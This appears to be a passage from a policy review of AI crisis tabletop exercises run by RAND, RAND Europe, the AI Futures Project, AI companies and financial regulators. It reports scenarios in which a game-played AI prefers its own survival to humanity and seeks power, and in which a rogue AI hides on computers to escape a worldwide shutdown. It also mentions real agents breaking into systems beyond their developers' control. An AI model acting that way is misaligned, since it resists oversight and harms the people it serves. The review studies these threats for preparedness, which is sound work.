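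Smith and colleagues propose a better test as one of their next steps. In future runs, players may start with some of what earlier groups asked for, such as a rapid way to attribute an attack. If they still can't agree on what to do, attribution was not the main obstacle.

### Seventeen officials and 33 analysts

RAND invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations, but most players in the four runs were researchers.

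| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were officials. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts, while the first three runs had six officials among 39 players. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. A junior analyst may know more about AI than a Cabinet secretary, but is less likely to know what a department can get done the same day.

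The fourth run makes the results more useful than the totals suggest, because all its players were current or former officials. Anything that Smith and colleagues report from all the exercises therefore happened in that group too. This covers several of the main findings, including the argument over who was responsible, the doubts about a mass shutdown and the wish for a channel to China. For points from one or two runs, such as the worry about telephones, a reader can't tell whether officials or analysts raised them. The table also combines serving and former officials, so it doesn't show how many players could have taken what they learned back to a government job.

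The choice of departments may also have affected the results. Players didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Smith and colleagues don't name Homeland Security among the departments invited. Someone from there might have known the answer, or confirmed that nobody in government did, so it is hard to tell whether the government lacked this knowledge or only the players did.

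None of this matters much for RAND's purpose of collecting issues from people with varied experience, but it does matter if someone cites the exercises as evidence of what the US government would do. Only one session, with eleven people, is relevant to that question, and the report doesn't describe it separately.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a crisis without an attack. US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

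Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. The Chinese timetable was based on the assumption that the technology could be ready in a year, and the American company had an obvious interest in being believed. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims. They also discussed what was holding American companies back, and often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

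Players disagreed mainly about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder Chinese work, sometimes at the risk of a confrontation. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

Predd and colleagues found that players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Someone who takes AGI to mean a system that can do most people's intellectual work might expect a rival to catch up in a year or two, while someone who takes it to mean a system that rapidly makes itself more capable might expect the leader to stay ahead for good. Players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive action that would cut short the government's usual procedures.

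Better intelligence would help less in Two Moonshots than in Robot Insurgency, where much of the committee's argument about China is over once members know who attacked Los Angeles. In Two Moonshots, two players could accept every fact in the briefing and still have a disagreement that an office for testing AI models can't settle, because one fears China more and the other fears AI more.

RAND has since published a third case, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed by AI starts a pandemic. The players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They most wanted better surveillance for new diseases.

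In all three scenarios, players wanted the government to be better at finding out what was going on. This is a sensible request that many different people have made. But the organisers deliberately made each crisis uncertain so that players would have enough to discuss for two hours. The specific information players wanted is therefore more useful to know than the fact that they wanted more.

### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

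The European exercises included more officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises used the Day After method and a scenario based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks.

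The crisis centres on FlowGPT, a fictional frontier AI model. The players' government has publicly backed and funded its developer. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor appears with few safety constraints.

In the first turn, players can press the developer of FlowGPT to tighten its safeguards or restrict who may use the model. This no longer works in the second turn, because criminals already have an open-weight model on their own computers. The change makes better use of two turns than simply raising the death toll, because players find out how much of their first plan depended on a company's cooperation.

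Even in the first turn, using that hold on the developer was awkward for the government. Acting against FlowGPT meant damaging a company it considered a strategic asset and admitting that it had backed the wrong product or supervised it badly. The government also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks itself, so it had to rely on the developer's voluntary assessment. American players faced a milder version of this problem in Two Moonshots, where the government had not already funded the company making the claims.

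Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, but they list seven. Besides the state-backed developer, the unreliable risk assessments and the open-weight model, players discussed how to protect critical infrastructure, with proposals ranging from restricting access to the AI model to staging practice attacks on important systems. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Finally, they considered how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to build something lasting.

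The remaining issue was when a growing number of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis instead of a routine problem for the cyber agency. Players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and one of their priorities was to agree on thresholds in advance. A threshold such as "hospitals in three regions have been offline for a day" is easy to apply but is reached late. "Attacks have doubled in a month" is reached earlier, but that could also happen because companies have become better at reporting attacks. Choosing between the risk of a late alarm and the risk of a false one is easier before the attacks begin.

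Players named five other priorities:

- Reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks, so that ministers know what to protect first.
- Technical staff who can evaluate AI models without relying on the developer.
- Specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, which players found more useful than either broad warnings or silence.
- International arrangements that can start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.
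- A regular flow of information from developers to government.

Governments could use public funding and purchasing as leverage for the last of these. Players had been reluctant to act against FlowGPT because of the same money, so governments would have to put the terms in the contract from the start, before the company becomes too important to confront.

These results come from 45 to 60 officials across three countries, so they represent officials better than the Robot Insurgency results do. But the organisers had their own interests. The UK AI Security Institute exists to evaluate AI models independently of their developers, and in the scenario, the players' government couldn't do this. The players concluded that governments should be able to. They may well be right, but the exercise made that conclusion almost inevitable.

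### The scenarios beside the events of 2026

Real events soon partly resembled the European scenario. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and break in. They ran it on cheap open models or bought access to models from illegal resellers.

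This matches the scenario in its main features, including the open models. The exercise presented the misuse of a company's model first and then a model that nobody controls, but in the autumn of 2026 the two problems arose together. A government that puts pressure on a developer in such a case can't be sure that the attackers are using that developer's model, or that they won't switch to an open one.

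The scenario also centred on the AI model, while the NCSC's account emphasises the attack software built around it. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences. Restricting a model does little to stop the use of a tool that is publicly available and can run on many models, and banning the tool would also deprive defenders of it.

The organisers deserve only limited credit for foresight, because the warnings were already public when Shamir and colleagues published in July, two months before the rise. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had said of AI's effect on cyber security that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

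The attack on the European Commission is a useful event to compare with Robot Insurgency. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after press reports. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted staff systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. According to Politico, the EU's cyber response team had identified the tool as ARTEX, a publicly available AI hacking platform. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

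So investigators seem to have found the tool but not the attacker. When the Commission confirmed the attack, four weeks after detecting it, the culprit was still "an unknown individual or group" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). In Robot Insurgency, players learn who was responsible after a week. RAND was right that attribution would be difficult, but its scenario may resolve it too quickly. A session in which players never find out would be less satisfying but probably more realistic. Some exercises avoid the problem by naming the attacker in the scenario. In a July tabletop exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, members of Congress weighed responses to cyberattacks that the scenario attributed to China (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

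The Commission case also shows why thresholds are hard to write. Ten days without a working payroll system was a serious nuisance for the EU's executive arm, but few governments would call a Cabinet meeting over it. They might if fifty organisations had the same trouble in one month, though no single attack would look like the start of a crisis. RAND's American scenarios begin with a shock that makes the meeting necessary, whereas the autumn's attacks built up gradually, which is closer to the problem the European players were arguing about.

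The winter of 2025–26 passed without the worldwide physical attack on vehicles, robots and power systems described in Robot Insurgency. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement predicted AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within the next two years, so the agency takes part of the scenario seriously. The announcement didn't say that AI agents would launch such attacks on their own.

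Agents acting outside their developers' control are no longer purely fictional, however. In 2026 several AI companies acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and AI agents were also behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. These cases support RAND's decision to take the subject seriously and make the first turn more believable than it was in spring 2025. They are still far from the second turn, with its factories and worldwide spread. A company running a test also knows which model it is running and has records to examine, whereas the players in Robot Insurgency had neither.

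Both sets of scenarios gave little attention to ordinary security failures. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI agents could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. Players did ask for stronger infrastructure and for reviews of cyber defences. But people playing Cabinet members will tend to choose measures that Cabinets control, such as shutdown orders, deterrence and diplomacy, while the staff who could find a forgotten key work several levels below them.

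### What governments have done with the results

It is difficult to trace any government decision to these exercises. The next steps in the Robot Insurgency report are further RAND exercises with new scenarios and better-prepared options. The clearest sign of government interest is that public bodies now help to organise the sessions. The UK AI Security Institute helped to develop the European exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025.

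Even a matching decision would be weak evidence that the exercise had an effect. If France opened a new office for testing AI models next year, the idea could have come from the exercise, from the International AI Safety Report behind it, or from elsewhere. A plan or budget that named the exercise as its reason would be stronger evidence, as would a second session showing that the same officials now had a threshold and knew what it was. Some changes may also be secret, since a government that has found a weakness in its power grid's defences has good reason not to announce the repair.

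RAND's own history gives some reason for caution. In the 1990s it applied the Day After method to cyberattacks in *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* summarises the advice from three runs with senior national security officials and others. The proposals included creating a single office close to the president to lead the response, and looking into a minimum information infrastructure that would keep the country functioning through a severe attack. About thirty years later, the players in Robot Insurgency asked for secure communications and for backup systems for finance, food and health care. Perhaps nobody had built enough of what the earlier players wanted, or perhaps it existed and the later players had never heard of it, which would be almost as bad in a real attack.

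The findings are also hard to act on because the playbooks in the Robot Insurgency report are only short descriptions of plans that somebody should write. Examples include rules of engagement for new kinds of threat and a way to shut down vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents. Players can discover in two hours that such a plan is missing, but writing it takes months of work by people who know the networks, the law and the companies involved. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players could criticise draft playbooks instead of asking for them.

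## Exercises run by forecasters and AI companies

RAND's exercises put officials in a simulated crisis for two hours. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, runs a longer game in which players simulate the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI companies also rehearse crises, but disclose much less about their exercises. The forecasters and the companies both have strong views about how AI will develop, and the companies also have commercial interests to protect.

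### A game that starts from a forecast

The game developed alongside *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how companies might build superintelligence within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, suits 8 to 14 people and has been run more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

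The game starts in April 2027 of the written story. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI system that programs better than the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. Both sides are using AI to speed up their research. The organisers start here because it is the last point in their story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene before then, and that no company will soon be secure enough to stop China from stealing its AI. After that point they expect governments to consider extreme moves, so they let players decide what happens.

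This keeps the build-up from taking up the afternoon, but participants don't play through the years when better security might have prevented the theft.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a session in which he played the AI. A dozen people took part, including two who played the US president and his chief of staff and one who represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round simulated a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training even better AI, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If the introduction and debrief take an hour, a four-hour session has time for six such rounds. At three months each, they would run from April 2027 to October 2028.

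Adler began by rolling dice to determine his AI character's values. The organisers use dice because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones may or may not share human values. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil, but he was supposed to choose its survival over the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted.

Having a person play the AI is better than settling its safety with one dice roll at the end. One player spends the whole afternoon looking for ways to gain power, and the others have to notice. But Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his, so the group has to decide what something much cleverer than all of them could do.

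*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a player's account of an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, with former officials and well-known AI thinkers. The AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to unplug AI systems worldwide. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end the players largely agreed that they had lost, because that AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

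Nobody played out the AI's comeback. The players lost because they believed that a superintelligence at large would win, and some of them probably believed that before the exercise. The delay is a more useful finding, because a government could check how long shutting down its data centres would really take, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

According to the AI Futures Project's loose summary, most sessions end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. In some sessions, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen in every session, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions have reached a third world war. The summary gives no counts, so the exact frequencies are unclear. The game's design makes superintelligence and cyberattacks very likely, because AI improves every round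 and play begins just after a theft.

A facilitator from the project guides play and has to rule quickly on whatever the players think up. One player complained about this in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay about a different exercise. The player wanted to trust that the game was responding accurately to creative strategies, but felt that its responses depended on what the facilitator had time to work out. Their session had lasted more than six hours, and they thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of the other exercise.

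The shorter exercise was *The Endgame*, which D. Scott Phoenix designed for about 40 players and planned to present to AI executives at a conference. In a trial in Berkeley, some players couldn't tell whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligence acting for itself or a group of people misusing powerful models. The difference matters a lot to an AI company because it affects who gets the blame.

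### Drills inside the companies

Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October 2026) that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

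An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. The exercises sound more like tabletop exercises than wargames. The spokesperson didn't say who takes part, whether anybody plays an attacker, or what OpenAI has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment, so Curi's reporting is the only source for its part in the planning.

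The planning focuses on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. The companies were already talking to Congress by then. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes separate classified briefings in April, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each told committee staff about their latest models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure.

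The two companies had already warned publicly of such an attack in August, when they and more than 100 others signed an open letter, covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants. In October it emerged that the two companies were also preparing for anger over such an attack.

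In an earlier exercise, in June 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia joined federal officials for what Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. The participants were working out how to respond to an attack on an AI system, whereas by 2026 the executives were mainly worried about attacks carried out with AI.

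Curi also reports that the planners expected Democrats to do well in the November midterms and then to move fast to shut AI down after a catastrophe. They expected a shutdown to be hard because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download open-weight models capable of harm. These difficulties are real, but they are also arguments for leaving AI companies alone, and a company that rehearses them will be well prepared to make those arguments.

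It would be more reassuring to know that the companies also rehearse what only they can do. A drill could test how many hours it takes to find the accounts behind an attack, and establish who may withdraw a model that millions of customers rely on. A drill about one company's model might still miss attacks that use several. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, the attacker allegedly used Chinese models to steal customers' data and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. The companies may already practise for such cases without telling reporters.

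### Who chooses the danger

The people who write a scenario decide what the players will be afraid of, as RAND did with its rogue agents, and largely determine which remedies will look sensible. This influence is a stronger objection to exercises run by forecasters and AI companies, because both also have a preferred remedy.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* aimed for accuracy and was not a recommendation. In July 2026 their group, the AI Futures Project, did make a recommendation in *AI 2040*. Its "Plan A" is an international deal under which all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The group says tabletop exercises helped inform the plan. It has also run a version of its game in which the US government is competent, takes the danger seriously and leads an international pause. One player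 reports that the humans won that version easily.

An official who plays that game for an afternoon will probably leave thinking well of Plan A. The plan may be good, but the organisers gave the United States the government that the plan needs, and one of a sceptic's main doubts would be whether the country will ever have such a government.

Authors don't fully control the lesson readers take from a scenario. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview with US Vice President JD Vance about a pause in AI development. Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and what would happen to Americans if it didn't. The essay argues that if *AI 2027* was supposed to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, it failed completely. A story in which China steals the best American model can easily persuade a reader that America should hurry.

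The best argument for these organisers is that they know the technology. Companies see their models months before anyone else and have records of how people misuse them. Among the forecasters, Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that *AI 2027*, which he helped to write, correctly predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026. He is not a neutral judge, but the prediction was specific enough for others to check. People who don't follow AI closely would probably write scenarios based on last year's models.

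This defence applies to about half of what happens in the game. Knowing how to train a language model is not much help with political questions, such as how Beijing would respond to an American ultimatum or whether a president would nationalise a company.

The other defence is that people can challenge the organisers' stated assumptions. The AI Futures Project pays $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work, at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. In November 2025 it also added a note to *AI 2027* to correct misreadings, explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. These practices count in the forecasters' favour, but outsiders can't challenge the companies' scenarios in the same way because they are private. The bounties also cover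 only written work, while much of what players experience comes from rulings that a facilitator makes on the spot.

### Changing the author or the starting point

*AI 2027* has two endings, one disastrous and one more hopeful, that branch from roughly the same premises. Two endings are better than one, but the same people wrote both. A sponsor could instead commission a second scenario from someone who disagrees with the first author, such as an economist who expects AI to spread slowly, and have the same group play both. If the players in both games ask for a way to verify companies' claims, that request depends less on either author's assumptions.

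Truly independent authors are hard to find. The AI Futures Project thanks many people for reviewing *AI 2027*, including Adler, who later played the AI, and Matt Chessen, a co-author of RAND's Two Moonshots report. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, convened an independent group of experts to criticise its AI scenarios in structured sessions, which is a good model. It also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Consulting people who know the subject is reasonable, but similar scenarios from this circle shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

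The AI Futures Project recommends testing proposed remedies with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. A policy's supporters try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, and see where the story becomes hard to believe. The group did this with Plan A, published its assumptions and compared the plan with four alternatives. The method's weakness is that supporters also judge what is plausible. A game could fix this by letting an opponent of the plan choose which parts of it to test, for example by playing a government that signs the deal but hides a data centre.

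Organisers can also keep the same game but change its starting point, as the AI Futures Project and a group that borrowed its exercise have done.

| Starting point | How it ended |
|---|---|
| April 2027, with China holding a stolen copy of the best US model | Usually superintelligence, with or without human control |
| A competent US government that fears AI and leads a pause | The humans won easily |
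| A competent Chinese government that fears both AI and American dominance | The AIs won easily |
| January 2029, with China exporting AI-run chicken farming | The US and China came close to a world war |

In the third version, China wanted a pause but had little to bargain with. The United States had far more computing power, and even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support China's proposal. Play also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so a different player might have done better. The player who reported both results took part in only one game of each kind, too few to measure anything. Still, the contrast suggests that a pause depends mostly on whether the United States wants one, and more runs could test this.

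The chicken-farming version is the *AGI × Animals Wargame* by Sentient Futures, a group that works on the welfare of all sentient beings. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged and then wrote its own scenario. Concern about food security kept overriding the players' campaigns for animals, and every run ended in escalation between the US and China.

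The game about chickens changed the date and the subject but kept much of the original's structure, and two members of the AI Futures Project helped with it. Its outcome therefore doesn't show that this rivalry overwhelms everything else. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests that including only two states may presuppose a conflict between them, and favors a small community of powers with shifting alliances. *The Endgame* originally had a European team too, but its players apparently found little to do.

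The AI Futures Project has also begun to vary the companies. In *AI 2027* the leading American developer dominates, whereas in the group's written scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) it has two rivals only a month behind. At its workshop with the Canadian government, CIGI asked about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives to consider several possible futures built from a list of key uncertainties. Considering several futures is less exciting than playing a rogue AI, but it makes it harder for participants to mistake one of them for the forecast.

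An easy variation would be a false alarm. Players would get the same frightening first briefing, shut down whatever they thought necessary, and learn in the last round that a badly configured server, not a rogue AI, had caused the problem. They would then have to explain the shutdown to the hospitals that had lost their booking systems.

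## Exercises by financial and cyber authorities

A financial regulator has legal power over the firms that take part in its exercises, whereas think tanks, forecasters and AI companies can only hope that players act on what they learn. In principle, a regulator could run an exercise and then order a bank to repair its backups. But regulators often keep exercises separate from orders, because a bank that expects an order will be careful about what it admits.

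Regulators have mostly added AI to exercises they already ran for ordinary cyberattacks and computer failures. Those attacks were already getting worse. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Liz Oakes said the NCSC reported more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

### From a discussion to a real break-in

Suppose a central bank worries that criminals with AI agents could corrupt the payment records of several banks at once. It has four main ways to investigate this risk, from least to most demanding.

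| Method | Who takes part | What it measures | What the regulator can require afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among authorities | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Whether officials know who decides and whom to call | Nothing from firms, but the authorities can change their own plans |
| Sector-wide simulation | Banks, exchanges and payment companies, often with authorities | How well firms share information and coordinate during an incident | Usually nothing directly; the regulator can urge boards to use the lessons |
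| Operational stress test | Selected firms, which supply data and attend workshops | How far a disruption would spread and whether firms could limit the damage | Little in the British version, which is voluntary, though the regulator can change its standards |
| Live security test | One firm and a team of hired attackers | Whether the attackers can get in and whether the firm notices | Repairs to the weaknesses that the attackers found |

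A live test gives a regulator the firmest grounds for ordering a firm to act. In the Bank of England's scheme, called CBEST, security specialists attack a firm's live systems, imitating groups that might target it. ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* reported at the launch that the scheme would use pre-approved specialists. If the specialists reach the payment records, they have shown that the weakness is real. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the firm is secure, because a small team had limited time and criminals with AI agents can try many more approaches at once. The Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

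The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes an exploratory tool that systemic firms, meaning those whose failure could harm the whole financial system, join voluntarily and in rotation. The Bank then publishes general themes. Its test of whether banks have enough capital is more like an exam, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) has an annex with results for each bank.

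In the 2024 test, firms that provide or use wholesale financial services modelled how hypothetical disruptions would affect them. They supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank examined how disruption could spread financially, operationally and through loss of confidence. For example, a bank that can't send payments may leave another bank short of cash, and customers who hear about it may withdraw their money from both.

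The regulator learns most by combining the firms' answers. Suppose ten banks all plan to move to the same backup provider if their cloud service fails, and each would need 15 percent of the provider's spare capacity. Each plan would work alone, but together the banks would need 150 percent of that capacity. A bank could not discover this from its own plan, and neither could a team attacking one bank in a live test.

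A simulation might expose the same problem when ten banks ring the same provider within an hour. It also shows how people behave when they are tired and short of information, which a calculation leaves out. Trade associations can run these exercises as well as regulators. SIFMA (2026), which represents American securities firms, reported on its Quantum Dawn VIII exercise of November 2025, in which nearly 1,000 participants faced a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a failure of financial infrastructure and a state-backed cyberattack, all at once. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* page concludes that the sector is confident in its resilience, though an industry body would have trouble announcing the opposite. The page also says that some members need to understand systemic risks better.

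### The G7's cyberattack and its plan for AI

The G7 Cyber Expert Group has coordinated the cyber policies of the G7 countries' financial authorities since 2015. Its *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes an exercise, completed on 18 May 2026, about a large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part. They tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops on incident response, recovery and crisis communication.

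AI doesn't seem to have figured in the scenario, since the announcement doesn't mention it there. Yet G7 finance ministers began a meeting on the same day as the exercise with AI-enabled attacks on the financial system on their agenda (Jiji Press, *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris*, 2026). The group also had plenty of time to mention AI, because the announcement wasn't published until 31 July (Bank of Canada, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*, 2026).

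Leaving AI out may not have mattered much. An organiser could change "criminals" to "criminals using AI" in the first briefing without affecting any of the players' decisions. Adding AI changes the exercise only if it changes the problem the players face, for instance by multiplying the number of simultaneous attacks, shortening the time to respond, or making it unclear whether any person controls the attacker.

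The exercise is also hard to judge because the announcement calls it successful but gives no findings and doesn't describe anything that went wrong. The announcement reports one decision, to adopt a long-term strategy of running such simulations more often and more consistently. The previous exercise was in 2024 and, according to Banque de France, involved 23 authorities and some private companies. The 2026 announcement names only public authorities, so this exercise was probably more like a discussion among officials than a simulation of the whole sector.

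EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop drills on AI risks. She made the announcement the day after ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok. Officials set no date for the drills.

The French presidency's statement, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* item, was more cautious, saying that ministers "discussed" what frontier AI models mean for cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen collective preparedness. The Italian news agency took this as only partial confirmation of a *Financial Times* report about tabletop exercises. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026) has a stronger headline, "G7 countries will hold AI stress tests for banks" in English, but its summary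 describes talks about simulation exercises. The difference matters to banks because they could be asked for data in a stress test but need not be involved in a discussion among officials.

### The Bank of England's three exercises

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that financial firms are becoming more connected through shared technologies and providers.

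In the first exercise, in October, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank convenes, simulated a disruption at one of those shared providers, a global cloud computing company. This appears to be the exercise the Bank calls SIMEX26. The Bank is running a stress test on a matching scenario throughout 2026, so it should be able to compare how firms behaved in the simulation with what they calculated in the stress test.

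A real outage happened in the same month. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reported on 20 October that customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and other banks were having problems. Organisers can use an outage like this to check their scenario with little effort, for example by seeing whether the banks that reported trouble were the ones the exercise had predicted. But the outage and the exercise scenario are both easier to deal with than an attack in one respect, because a broken cloud service doesn't react to attempts to repair it.

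Business Quarter reported on 28 November that financial authorities would hold the second exercise, the one about AI, in December. It would examine how they would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. By 5 December the authorities had apparently not announced that it had taken place.

Simultaneous incidents are worth including in exercises because planners often assume that everybody will be free to deal with a single emergency. Suppose the authorities have 12 specialists and a serious incident needs five. They can handle two incidents, but a third leaves them three people short, and somebody has to decide which bank waits. The officials in the European cabinet exercises struggled to agree on when many attacks become a crisis, and the authorities will need to settle that before they can divide up their specialists.

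The third exercise will add frontier AI to the Bank's 2027 operational stress test. It will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability and how firms would restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years.

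The stress test may be too slow for this. The Bank launched the 2026 test in April and plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. If the 2027 test keeps to the same timetable, the findings about AI will appear in summer 2028, after most of those two years have passed. In the open letter they signed in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others gave organisations only months to prepare. The December exercise partly makes up for the delay, since officials can, within a week, change a contact list or a rule about who makes decisions.

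The Bank of England is also worried about AI risks other than cyberattacks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said in April that tests would focus on "herding", where AI trading systems make a fall in the market worse by all reacting alike. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10 percent chance of selling in a panic. If they decide independently, about ten will sell. If they all rely on the same AI model, the average is still ten, but there is a 90 percent chance that nobody sells and a 10 percent chance that all 100 sell at once and the market crashes.

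People around a table can't imitate this well, because they aren't copies of one another. The Bank would do better to run the actual trading systems in a simulated market. It can also study many kinds of firm at once through its system-wide exploratory scenario. The current one, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one option for the next scenario, though the Bank has made no decision.

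### When an exercise changes a rule

Earlier tests affected policy, which is hard to show for the Cabinet-level exercises. In 2022 the Bank asked firms to model a disruption that corrupted the data in a retail payments scheme. The firms had concentrated on finding another way to deliver payments, but the test showed that it was also important to reduce the harm while payments were stuck, for example by giving customers credit. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used this test to update its impact tolerance for payments, which is the most disruption it is willing to accept.

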